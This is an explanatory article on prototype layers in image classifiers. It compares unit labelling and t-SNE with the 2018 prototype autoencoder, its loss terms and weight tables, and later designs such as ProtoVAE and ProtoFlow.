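# Prototype layers in neural networks: from prototype autoencoders to part-prototype networks

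## Reading a network by its units or by its whole representation

A prototype layer, found mostly in image classifiers, compares a neural network's internal encoding of an input with a small set of learned examples, called prototypes. The network computes its answer from those comparisons, so a person can read them as an explanation. For example, the network labels a photograph a sparrow because its encoding lies close to those of certain typical sparrows. A 2018 prototype autoencoder compares whole images this way. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of images instead.

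Unlike prototype layers, older methods for interpreting a trained network assign meanings to its individual units or study its representation as a whole.

### A small image classifier

A network that sorts photographs into three species of bird might receive each photograph as 150,528 numbers, with three colour values for each of 224 by 224 pixels. A stack of convolutional layers, which slide small learned filters across the image, turns these into a 7 by 7 grid with 128 numbers at each position. (ProtoPNet uses the same grid for birds, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers per position.) These layers are the backbone. Their output is the photograph's latent representation, where "latent" means only that the numbers are internal to the network. The latent space is the space of all possible outputs.

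This block of numbers can be read by channel or by position. Each of the 128 channels has a value at all 49 positions, which form a 7 by 7 map of where that channel responds strongly. Such a channel is a unit, which many papers call a "filter" or "neuron". The 128 numbers at a single position form a vector, the latent patch, which belongs to one region of the photograph. Latent patches are points in space, so two of them can lie close together or far apart.

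An ordinary classifier commonly averages each unit's map into a single number. Its last layer then computes a score for each species by multiplying the 128 averages by that species' 128 weights and adding up the products. A unit with an average of 0.8 and a weight of 2 for "sparrow" contributes 1.6 to the sparrow score. A final step turns the three scores into probabilities. All of this arithmetic can be inspected, but nobody knows what a high value in unit 57 stands for.

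### Labelling single units

One remedy is to find a name for unit 57. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, built a method that does so automatically. It relies on Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked 1,197 visual concepts (colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes), most of them pixel by pixel. The method treats each unit as if its only job were to outline one of those concepts, and scores how well it does:

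1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 percent of the unit's values exceed, over all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold. Call this region $M_k$ for unit $k$.
4. Compare it with the region $L_c$ that people marked for concept $c$, over the whole data set:

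$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum |M_k\cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k\cup L_c|}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the ratio exceeds 0.04, and label the unit with the concept that scores highest. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8 percent of their area. Other thresholds hardly change the ranking of networks, though.

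Bau and colleagues tested whether the automatic labels make sense to people by asking online raters about units in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier with five convolutional layers. They included only units that people had already found interpretable. In the fifth layer, the raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels that humans had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, respectively. Some of the gap arises because Broden lacks some concepts, and a unit that matches a missing concept scores badly even if its meaning is clear.

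A deeper difficulty is that a concept may be spread over several units. A layer usually has far fewer units than there are concepts in a complex scene, so at least some concepts must be represented by combinations of units. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weight for every unit in a layer, separately for each concept, so that the weighted sum of the units' thresholded maps would outline the concept. They then compared the result with the best single unit. On average the combination outlined concepts better, and for some colours it did up to four times as well. In AlexNet's fifth layer, outlining worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Many units also contributed to several concepts. Labelling a unit "lamp" may therefore be correct but misleading, because the unit also responds to other things and the network relies on other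 units to recognise lamps.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. They randomly rotated the space of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent. The rotation need not make the network less accurate, since the next layer can undo it exactly. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the upper layers on scene recognition and reached 51.7 percent accuracy with such a rotation and 51.9 percent without it.

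The experiment counts against the hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues reject, that interpretability is "a property of the representation as a whole". If it were, all directions in the space would be about equally easy to name. Training evidently pushes nameable concepts towards single units. The experiment also shows that a network can classify equally well with few nameable units, so a count of labelled units reveals little about how it arrives at an answer. Zhou and colleagues also use labelled units to explain individual predictions, but the overlap score itself measures only alignment with a concept.

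### Mapping the whole representation

The other approach is to look at how the encoded inputs lie relative to one another, rather than at individual units. The usual tool is t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) presented in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It plots high-dimensional points on a two-dimensional map. For the bird classifier, each photograph becomes one dot, and if training went well, the dots of each species tend to cluster together.

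The method first turns distances into probabilities. For every pair of encoded images $x_i$ and $x_j$ it computes how likely $x_i$ would be to pick $x_j$ as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The user sets a "perplexity", roughly the number of neighbours that should count, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each point to match it. The algorithm then averages the two directions of each pair and computes similar probabilities for the dots on the map. It moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible. It penalises placing near neighbours far apart much more than placing distant points side by side, so the map preserves local neighbourhoods better than the overall layout.

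A flat map can't preserve every distance between points in a high-dimensional space. In ten dimensions, for example, eleven points can all be equally far from each other, which is impossible in two. t-SNE uses a probability curve for the map with heavier tails than the Gaussian above, which lets moderately distant points move further apart and opens gaps between clumps.

It is easy to read too much into those gaps. In Distill's *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (2016), Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson applied t-SNE to two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and the clusters came out about the same size in the plot. Distances between clusters were also unreliable, and at a low perplexity, 500 points of random noise appeared to form dramatic clusters.

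*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) supports such warnings with a proof that any data set with clear clusters has an "impostor", a data set with almost no separation between the clusters but exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula above by the same factor, which cancels. As the constant grows, the differences in distance shrink towards zero, but the order of each point's neighbours stays the same. t-SNE also hides extreme outliers, because it cannot place one point very far from all the others. Clumps on a map therefore don't guarantee well-separated clusters in the data, although earlier theory does guarantee that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear as clumps.

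A tidy t-SNE map is evidence that the backbone has grouped the species, but even a faithful map does not show what any coordinate means or how the network gets from the encoding to an answer. The t-SNE calculation uses only distances, which rotation does not change. The AlexNet layer that Bau and colleagues rotated therefore has the same possible maps before and after, although the rotation removed four fifths of its distinct concept detectors. The calculation also does not use the last layer's weights. If they were replaced with random numbers, the classifier would fail on most photographs, but the map of the layer below would stay the same.

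### Reasoning from cases

Prototype layers take their idea from case-based reasoning, an older tradition in which a new situation is matched to cases with known solutions, so distances produce the answer. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, trace this tradition to studies of human decisions, including work on experienced fire officers, who match a new fire to typical cases in which certain actions usually succeed.

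The simplest version in machine learning is the nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores all training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. The explanation is the neighbour itself, but the method needs the entire training set, and nobody can survey thousands of examples to learn how it generally behaves. A prototype classifier keeps only a few. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, write the rule as

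$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\min_{l}\ \min_{z\in P_l} d(x,z)$$

where $P_l$ is the set of prototypes for class $l$ and $d$ is any measure of dissimilarity. If every training example is a prototype, the rule becomes nearest neighbour again.

Choosing the prototypes takes most of the work. Bien and Tibshirani draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate. For each class, they look for a set of prototypes that gives a small sum when they add the number of the class's training examples left uncovered, the number of examples covered from other classes, and a small penalty for each prototype. On 7,291 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, the method picked sevens with and without a serif but avoided sevens that resemble a one. It also chose many more zeros than ones, because handwritten zeros vary more.

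A prototype alone does not show in which respects a new case resembles it. The Bayesian Case Model describes each cluster in the data with a prototype, which is a real observation, and a list of the features that matter for that cluster. In a demonstration with 240 cartoon faces, one cluster had a green, square face as its prototype, and colour and shape as the features that mattered. Kim and colleagues also tested how well people understood the clusters in a data set. Participants did significantly better with this model's output than with that of a standard topic model, which describes each cluster by lists of probabilities.

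The note works because people already have words for colour and shape. A neural network's latent space has 128 unnamed coordinates, and the experiments on units give little reason to expect a clean name for each. Neural prototype models have the advantage of learning the space in which they measure distance, whereas Bien and Tibshirani take a dissimilarity as given. But they then measure closeness in a space that no person designed.

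### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

Network Dissection and t-SNE are applied to a network after it is trained and play no part in its predictions, so their results are post hoc explanations. Heat maps that highlight the pixels with the most influence on an output are also post hoc. A nearest-prototype classifier has a built-in explanation, because the comparison that a person inspects is the same one that produced the label.

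In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that the difference between built-in and post hoc explanation matters because a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it describes. Their example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score and found race important in the approximation. The paper argues that ProPublica then wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race in the same way. Rudin and Chen also helped create ProtoPNet, so this argument comes from advocates of built-in explanation. The paper does distinguish models whose whole calculation a person can follow from models that a person can follow only in part. A network with a prototype layer is of the second kind, because its backbone is still an ordinary stack of convolutional layers.

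Chen and colleagues say that they do not quantify the interpretability of ProtoPNet's units, because doing so would take a large data set with fine-grained labels made for the network's own task. Broden suits networks that recognise scenes and everyday objects, whereas a network that separates 200 species of bird may detect details for which Broden has no label. This is a sound practical reason not to use Broden, and it agrees with the caveat of Bau and colleagues about missing concepts. However, it leaves open whether ProtoPNet's units have nameable meanings, and it does not show that the representation as a whole has one.

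Chen and colleagues instead examine what they call the network's "reasoning process". They claim that the comparisons with prototypes are "actually used during classification" and that the process is "qualitatively similar to that of humans". Anyone can check the first claim against the network's arithmetic, but the second also needs evidence about what people find similar.

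## The prototype autoencoder: classifying by distance to decodable prototypes

Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning Through Prototypes*, attached a prototype classifier to an autoencoder. An autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that list. The classifier receives only the distances between the compressed image and a few learned points called prototypes. The prototypes lie in the same space as the compressed images, so the decoder can turn them into pictures too. Three of the paper's four authors (Li, Chen and Rudin) later worked on ProtoPNet.

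### From an image to class probabilities

Li and colleagues explain the design with MNIST, a standard set of grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Four convolutional layers shrink the image to a 2 by 2 grid with 10 numbers at each position. The network then flattens the grid into one vector of 40 numbers, called the code. The code represents the whole image as a single point $\mathbf z$ in a 40-dimensional space, so each prototype also stands for a whole image. The bird classifier described earlier instead had a separate latent patch for each grid position.

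The prototype layer computes the squared distance between $\mathbf z$ and each of the $m$ prototypes:

$$p(\mathbf z)=\big[\|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_1\|^2,\ \|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_2\|^2,\ \dots,\ \|\mathbf z-\mathbf p_m\|^2\big]$$

The last layer turns these distances into class scores, $\mathbf v=W\,p(\mathbf z)$, just as the ordinary bird classifier did with its unit averages. The weight matrix $W$ has one row for each of the $K$ classes and one column for each prototype. A softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

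$$s(\mathbf v)_k=\frac{\exp(v_k)}{\sum_{k'=1}^{K}\exp(v_{k'})}$$

A second path leads from the code to the decoder, which has four layers and outputs an image of the original size. This path shapes the latent space during training and turns the prototypes into images, but the class probabilities do not depend on it.

The prototype autoencoder measures distance between learned codes rather than between images because a code can place two versions of the same image close together even when their pixels differ. For example, shifting a handwritten 4 two pixels to the right changes a large share of its pixel values, though it is still plainly the same 4. Li and colleagues note that methods such as nearest neighbours tend to perform poorly on raw pixels.

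In a simple case, each class has one prototype and the weight matrix is fixed at $W=-I$, which has $-1$ on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Each class's score is then minus the squared distance from the image to that class's prototype. If an image lies at squared distances of 0.2, 1.5 and 2.0 from the prototypes of three classes, the scores are $-0.2$, $-1.5$ and $-2.0$. Their exponentials are 0.819, 0.223 and 0.135, which add up to 1.177. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.70, 0.19 and 0.11.

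In this special case the network always chooses the class with the nearest prototype, as in the rule of Bien and Tibshirani, but it also gives each class a probability. These probabilities do not directly measure resemblance. With $-2$ on the diagonal instead of $-1$, the network would give the first class a probability of 0.91 for the same image at the same distances.

Usually nobody knows in advance how many prototypes each class needs, so Li and colleagues also learn $W$ during training, which lets every prototype influence every class. On MNIST they used 15 prototypes for the ten digits, so $W$ has 150 weights. The prototypes have no class labels, so a person has to look at a prototype's weights to find out which digit it supports.

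### The loss and its two interpretability terms

Training adjusts the encoder, the decoder, the prototypes and the weights together so as to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$L=E+\lambda R+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy, which penalises wrong classifications. For each training image, it takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and then averages over the images. If the first class is correct in the example above, the image contributes $-\ln 0.70$, or about 0.36. $R$ is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an image and the decoder's version of it. Both terms are standard. The other two are specific to the prototypes:

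$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\|\mathbf p_j-f(\mathbf x_i)\|^2\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|f(\mathbf x_i)-\mathbf p_j\|^2$$

Here $f(\mathbf x_i)$ is the code of training image $i$, and $n$ is the number of images. $R_1$ is small when every prototype is close to some encoded image, and $R_2$ is small when every encoded image is close to some prototype.

A network can satisfy one of the two conditions and badly violate the other. Suppose the codes have a single coordinate and the four training images are at 0, 1, 10 and 11. Two prototypes at 0 and 1 give an $R_1$ of zero, since each sits exactly on an image, but $R_2$ is 45.25 because the images at 10 and 11 are far from both prototypes. If there are instead three prototypes at 0.5, 10.5 and 50, every image has a prototype close by and $R_2$ is only 0.25. $R_1$ is then about 507, because the third prototype is far from every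 image.

The two terms can also conflict. With two prototypes, $R_1$ is smallest when each is on an image, while $R_2$ is smallest when they are at the midpoints, 0.5 and 10.5. If both terms count equally, positions such as 0.25 and 10.25 are better, with a sum of 0.375 compared with 0.5 either on the images or at the midpoints. Li and colleagues weighted the two terms equally on MNIST, at 0.05 each. In actual training, the codes also move and the other two terms have their own effects, so the prototypes need not settle a quarter of the way between images. But the example shows that even a fully minimised loss may leave the prototypes near the training cases instead of on them.

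An approximation used in training ties the prototypes even less closely to the training images. Computing $R_1$ exactly would require searching the whole training set for every prototype at every step. Li and colleagues instead take the minimum only over the current minibatch, the small random batch of images used for that step. On MNIST, that is 250 of 55,000 images, or about 25 per digit. The nearest image in the minibatch is usually not the nearest in the training set, and it changes from step to step. Li and colleagues also randomly warp the images in each minibatch, a common way to prevent overfitting, so $R_1$ draws the prototypes towards the codes of distorted digits rather than those of the originals.

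The paper defines a prototype as "very close or identical to an observation in the training set". $R_1$ encourages the first, but nothing in the training enforces the second. (ProtoPNet does enforce it, through projection, which replaces each prototype with an actual latent patch from a training image.)

Li and colleagues argue that closeness is enough to make a prototype's picture meaningful, because a continuous decoder must turn two very close codes into similar-looking images. This is correct, but continuity does not determine how close the codes must be, since a continuous decoder can still change its output steeply over a short distance. Whether the prototypes are close enough has to be tested empirically.

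### Accuracy on three data sets

Li and colleagues trained the network on 55,000 MNIST images, kept 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. After 1,500 passes through the training data, it classified 99.22 percent of the test images correctly. They then trained two networks for comparison. The first had an ordinary layer with 15 outputs instead of the prototype layer, and it reached 99.24 percent. The second also lacked the decoder and used a different activation function, which made it a regular convolutional network, and it reached 99.23 percent.

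The differences amount to two images and one image out of 10,000, so the prototype layer evidently lowers accuracy very little on this data set. But MNIST is an easy test, since LeNet 5, a network from 1998, already reached 99.2 percent. Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to this case.

The second data set consists of computer-generated colour pictures of cars. Each of 183 car models appears from 11 angles, 15 degrees apart, and the task is to identify the angle. The training set has 1,859 pictures and the test set 154. With 11 prototypes, one for each angle on average, the network reached 93.5 percent accuracy on the test set. A version with no decoder and an ordinary layer in place of the prototype layer reached 94.2 percent, a difference of one picture (145 correct against 144). The result rules out a severe loss of accuracy, but the test set is too small to detect a moderate one.

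The two networks reached 98.2 and 99.8 percent accuracy on the training pictures, so the prototype network's accuracy fell slightly less from training to test. Li and colleagues suspect that $R_1$ and $R_2$ make a network less prone to overfitting, but leave the question to future work.

Fashion-MNIST, the third data set, has the same format as MNIST but shows ten types of clothing. The same network, again with 15 prototypes, reached 89.95 percent accuracy. For comparison, Li and colleagues cite results from the data set's website instead of training another network themselves. Convolutional networks of similar complexity scored 87.6 to 92.5 percent there, which puts the prototype network in the middle of the range.

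### What happens without R1 and R2

Li and colleagues used the cars to show what the two interpretability terms contribute. They retrained the network without one or both terms and decoded the prototypes. With both terms, the decoded prototypes look like cars at different angles. Without either, they do not look like real images. Removing only $R_1$ has much the same effect. Removing only $R_2$ makes some of the prototypes resemble each other, and the set no longer covers all the inputs.

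This agrees with the arithmetic on the line. Without $R_1$ to keep it near the data, a prototype can drift into a part of the latent space that the decoder was never trained to decode. Cross-entropy alone does not prevent this, because distances from meaningless points can still locate an input well enough for the last layer to classify it. $R_1$ and $R_2$ therefore make it possible to present the prototypes as cases. The evidence is a few images from one data set, judged by eye, though the failures that Li and colleagues describe are obvious.

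### Reading the weight table

For MNIST, the paper prints all 150 weights next to the decoded prototypes. By their looks, three prototypes are sixes, three are twos, two are threes, and each of the other seven digits has one. The three sixes differ in the shape of the loop, and the two threes in their curves. Li and colleagues call the digit that a decoded prototype resembles its visual class. For five of the fifteen prototypes, the table below gives the weight for the visual class, followed by the lowest and highest weights among the other nine digits:

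| Decoded prototype | Weight for its visual class | Lowest other weight | Highest other weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the 0 | −25.66 | −1.77 (for 9) | 6.16 (for 3) |
| third 6 | −11.20 | −3.29 (for 5) | 2.76 (for 7) |
| first 2 | −8.78 | −5.63 (for 1) | 3.49 (for 9) |
| second 2 | −13.31 | −0.69 (for 3) | 4.55 (for 5) |
| third 2 | −2.69 | −4.82 (for 7) | 4.95 (for 9) |

These weights multiply distances rather than similarities, so a large negative weight associates a prototype with a class. For the prototype that looks like a 0, each unit of squared distance lowers the score for class 0 by 25.66, with no reduction at zero distance. For fourteen of the fifteen prototypes, the most negative weight is for the class the decoded prototype looks like.

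Only the differences between a prototype's ten weights affect the predicted probabilities. Adding 5 to all ten would raise every class's score by the same amount, and the softmax would cancel the change. The small positive weights therefore matter little by themselves. The weight of $-25.66$ matters because it is far below the prototype's other nine.

The paper also follows one test image, a handwritten 6, through the network. Its squared distances from the three prototypes that look like a 6 are 0.29, 0.41 and 0.15. The next nearest are the 0 at 0.70, the 5 at 0.88 and the 8 at 0.98, and the remaining nine lie between 1.02 and 1.69. Li and colleagues report a probability of 99.99 percent for the correct digit. Multiplying the published distances by the published weights shows where that number comes from. These are the four highest scores, with rounding differences of 0.1:

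| Class | Points from prototypes that look like the class | Points from all other prototypes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −9.2 | 33.6 | 24.3 |
| 0 | −18.0 | 28.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | −15.4 | 23.9 | 8.5 |
| 8 | −20.0 | 24.0 | 4.0 |

The other six digits all score below $-6$. The three prototypes that look like a 6 lower the class 6 score by 9.2 points. They can only lower it, because each contributes a squared distance, which is never negative, multiplied by a negative weight. Class 6 still scores highest because the other classes lose more points through their own prototypes and gain fewer from the rest.

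Class 6 leads the runner-up, class 0, by 14.2 points, mostly because the image is far from the prototype that looks like a 0. That distance adds 19.2 points to the lead, while the three prototypes that look like a 6 reduce it by 7.8 and the other eleven add 2.8. Li and colleagues explain the table in general in a similar way, saying that each wrong class has a dissimilar prototype that sharply lowers its score, which leaves the right class with a comparatively high one.

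The resemblance to the sixes still matters, because an image has to be near a 6 to avoid a large penalty. If the image had been 1.3 away from all three sixes, with the other distances unchanged, class 6 would have scored about $-9$ and the network would have classified the image as an 8. But the natural explanation, "this is a 6 because it looks like these sixes", leaves out most of the calculation. In ProtoPNet, Chen and colleagues deliberately reduced the network's reliance on what they call a "negative reasoning process", in which the network assigns a bird to one species because it does not belong to another.

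Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024) avoid this problem with a stricter rule in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*. They also put prototypes into the latent space of an autoencoder, but each prototype has a fixed class and the nearest one determines the label. They call the 2018 design "less transparent" than theirs without elaborating, but the weight table supports them, since their rule explains a label with one prototype instead of fifteen. Their distance measure is more complex than plain distance, because training also learns how much each direction of the latent space counts. They tested the method only on pairs and small groups of digits, with accuracies from 91.5 to 99.5 percent, so it is not clear how much accuracy the stricter rule would lose on all ten.

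### A prototype that looks like a 2 and votes for 7 and 8

The last row of the first table is the exception among the fifteen. The decoded prototype looks like a 2, but its weight for class 2 is only $-2.69$, compared with $-4.82$ for class 7 and $-4.14$ for class 8.

Closeness to this prototype raises the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score for 2, though a reader who sees a new image beside it in the network's explanation will take the match as evidence for a 2. If an image moved one unit of squared distance closer while its other distances stayed the same, the score for 7 would rise by 4.82 points, the score for 8 by 4.14 and the score for 2 by 2.69. The score for 2 would gain on the scores for most other digits. The network still labels most real twos correctly because the other two prototypes that look like a 2 have much larger weights for that class.

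Li and colleagues interpret the prototype as shared by the classes 2, 7 and 8, so an image far from it is unlikely to be any of the three. They point out that the drawing would look like a 7 without its tail, and like an 8 if a line joined two of its endpoints. This may well be why training gave it those weights, but they arrived at the interpretation after looking at the weights, and no experiment tests it. One possible test is to erase the tail from images of twos and measure how their distance to this prototype changes.

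The sentence "it looks like this 2" combines three claims. The first is that the image's code lies close to the prototype, which anyone can verify from the prototype layer. The second is that this closeness is evidence for class 2, which depends on the weights and is false here in comparison with 7 and 8. The third is that the prototype is a 2. Only the decoder's picture supports this claim, because nothing in the classifier labels the prototype as a 2.

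### How far to trust the decoder's picture

Li and colleagues describe the network's explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". This is literally true of the distances and weights, but not of the decoded pictures, because the decoder takes no part in classification. Deleting the decoder after training would not change any predictions, and replacing it with a sharper one trained on the same codes would change only how the prototypes look.

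Still, the decoder is more closely connected to the network than a post hoc method is. It is trained with the encoder, and the reconstruction error forces the codes to retain enough information to redraw the image. On the MNIST training images, the squared error summed over all 784 pixels averages 4.22, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Li and colleagues conclude that the decoder can also draw the prototypes faithfully. However, they measured the error on codes of real images, and a prototype is not the code of any image, so their conclusion holds only as far as $R_1$ has kept the prototypes close to such codes.

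Veen and colleagues grouped zeros and ones into one class, and twos and threes into another. With one prototype per class, the decoded images resembled two digits laid on top of each other. With two, each image showed a single digit, although the training labels did not distinguish between the digits in a class. Accuracy hardly changed (91.5 against 92.9 percent), so a prototype can work well for classification without resembling a real digit. Veen and colleagues do not establish how distances between codes relate to distances between decoded images, which matters because people can only compare the images.

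The decoded clothes from Fashion-MNIST lack stripes, collars and texture, and the decoded cars all have the same average colour. Li and colleagues infer that the network has learned which information matters for the task, keeping the outline of a garment but ignoring the colour of a car when classifying its angle. This is plausible, especially for the cars, but a decoder that minimises squared error from a short code tends to blur fine detail whether or not the classifier uses it. If the code doesn't specify which of several colours is correct, their average gives the lowest expected error. The pictures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. If the decoder also dropped the stripes when reconstructing ordinary striped shirts, their absence from the prototypes would reveal nothing about the classifier in particular.

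All three data sets show single objects in a uniform style. Photographs are harder, and Chen and colleagues write that the 2018 decoder "fails to produce realistic prototype images" when trained on natural images. They say this while explaining why ProtoPNet has no decoder, and they give no measurements. The claim favours their newer design, but three of them were also admitting a weakness in a model they had helped build.

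In *AutoProtoNet*, Sandoval-Segura and Lawson (2022) added a decoder to a classifier that learns new classes from a few examples. Each class's prototype is the average of its examples' codes. On CIFAR-FS, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, they found the decoded prototypes "generally too blurry" for a person to judge whether the network had represented a class well. They attribute the blur partly to the low resolution. Averaging several codes may add to it, and their loss has no counterpart to $R_1$, so the result does not transfer directly to the 2018 network.

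Their accuracy figures also suggest that a latent space good for reconstructing photographs is not necessarily good for telling classes apart. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct photographs reached 46 percent accuracy on CIFAR-FS when they used its codes to choose among five classes, where guessing gives 20 percent. With the classification loss included, accuracy was 80 percent, the same as without a decoder. Much of what a decoder has to reconstruct in a photograph has nothing to do with the class. *HitNet* (2018), which decodes prototypes from a different type of network, lists the need to reconstruct the background, a shallow decoder and short codes as likely causes of the prototypes' shortcomings.

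Prototypes can also decode to poor pictures when the training images are not photographs. In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) trained a later prototype autoencoder to separate odd from even digits on an unbalanced version of MNIST, and most of its prototypes decoded to abstract shapes. Chen and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping the decoder and displaying patches of real training photographs, while others kept the decoder and changed the autoencoder.

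## Later models that keep a decoder

The decoder of the 2018 network is reliable only near the codes of real images, and training does not guarantee that the prototypes lie there. Some later designs are meant to make decoding more reliable around the prototypes, and others replace the decoder with an exact inverse of the encoder. A 2022 design also has a component called a decoder, but it draws heat maps on real photographs.

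### Prototypes inside a variational autoencoder

*ProtoVAE* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2022) builds on a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder maps each image to a distribution, given by a mean and a spread for each coordinate, rather than to a single point. The decoder is trained to rebuild the image from a random point drawn from that distribution, and a penalty stops the distributions from shrinking to points or drifting far away. This training makes the decoder more likely to produce a sensible picture from a code that doesn't come from any image, such as a prototype.

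In ProtoVAE a prototype is still a point in latent space, and each class has five or ten of them. The network compares the sampled code $\mathbf z$ with each prototype $\boldsymbol\phi$ using a formula taken from ProtoPNet:

$$\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf z,\boldsymbol\phi)=\log\frac{\|\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\phi\|^2+1}{\|\mathbf z-\boldsymbol\phi\|^2+\epsilon}$$

With a very small $\epsilon$, a squared distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.40 and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.41. A linear layer turns all the similarities into class scores, so closeness raises a score directly, whereas in the 2018 network it only reduced a penalty.

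The loss adds two terms to the usual cross-entropy. The first combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that pulls each image's cloud towards the prototypes of its class, in proportion to their similarity. In a standard VAE, the pull is towards the origin. If a class had two prototypes at the distances above, the nearer one would get 86 percent of the weight. With those weights fixed, the cloud would be pulled towards a point about a seventh of the way from the nearer prototype to the other.

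The second term keeps the prototypes of a class from collapsing onto its centre:

$$L_{\text{orth}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar\Phi_k^{T}\bar\Phi_k-I\big\|_F^2$$

The columns of $\bar\Phi_k$ are the prototypes of class $k$ minus their mean. The term would be zero if these columns were perpendicular and had length 1, but this is impossible because they add up to zero. The term is smallest when every two prototypes of the class are $\sqrt2$ apart, so it pushes the prototypes of every class towards the same spacing, however varied the class is. Gautam and colleagues mention a related limitation, that every class gets the same number of prototypes even though handwritten fours vary more than ones.

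Removing the second term on MNIST lowered accuracy only from 99.4 to 99.2 percent, but the prototypes collapsed. Removing only the pull towards the prototypes lowered accuracy to 58.8 percent and spoiled the decoded pictures. With both terms removed, however, the network reached 98.9 percent. Removing only the pull probably does damage because the prototypes are still held close together while the codes are free to spread out, though the paper does not discuss this.

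The 2022 accuracy figures, in percent and averaged over four runs, compare ProtoVAE with the same encoder followed by an ordinary linear classifier:

| Data set | ProtoVAE | Same encoder, no prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (32-by-32-pixel photographs, ten classes) | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| QuickDraw (doodles, ten classes) | 87.5 | 86.7 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 92.2 | 92.3 |

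The prototypes hardly reduced accuracy here, but the encoders were small. With ResNet-18, a deeper network pretrained on a large image collection, ProtoVAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 80.5 percent.

The decoded prototypes are clear for digits and blurry for CIFAR-10. With three prototypes per class, Gautam and colleagues found the automobile prototypes hard to recognize as cars, but with 20 they could make out cars facing different ways. They interpret blur as a sign that a prototype represents the "true mean" of a group of images. That may be part of the explanation, but the network's reconstructions of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images were also less crisp, so some of the blur must come from the decoder. Sharpness also depends on the weight given to the reconstruction error in training. When they set it to 100, whiskers appeared on the QuickDraw cats.

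ProtoVAE assigns each prototype to a class, but its last layer does not use that assignment. In a test on celebrity portraits, the network classified people as male or female with 98.2 percent accuracy, yet one of the "male" prototypes lay among the codes of women. Gautam and colleagues suspect that this prototype helps the network classify long-haired men. As with the 2018 prototype that looked like a 2, a reader has to check the last layer's weights to learn which class a match supports.

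### Exact inversion with a normalizing flow

Gautam and colleagues accept that their explanations "can only be as good as the decoder", and they suggest normalizing flows as one possible improvement. A normalizing flow consists entirely of reversible steps. One common step splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and replaces $b$ with $b+t(a)$, where $t$ can be any neural network. If $a=3$, $b=5$ and $t(3)=4$, the result is $(3, 9)$. Subtracting $t(3)$ from 9 recovers $b$, so $t$ itself need not be reversible. Training adjusts the steps until the codes follow a simple distribution. The same network then encodes images in one direction and generates them in the other.

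Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues (2024), in *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That*, built a classifier called ProtoFlow on such a network. Each prototype is a Gaussian distribution in latent space, with its own mean $\mu$ and its own spread along every coordinate. Each class has ten. For an image with code $\mathbf z=f(\mathbf x)$, the probability of class $y$ is that class's share of the total density:

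$$p(y\mid \mathbf x)=\frac{\sum_k w_{y,k}\,\mathcal N(\mathbf z;\mu_{y,k},\Sigma_{y,k})}{\sum_c\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\mathcal N(\mathbf z;\mu_{c,k},\Sigma_{c,k})}$$

Here $w_{y,k}$ is the learned weight of prototype $k$ within class $y$, and $\Sigma_{y,k}$ contains its spreads. If the sums for two classes are 0.03 and 0.01, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Each prototype adds density only to its own class, so no weight matrix can associate it with another class.

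To make a prototype visible, Carmichael and colleagues run the network backwards from its mean, or from random points drawn from its distribution.

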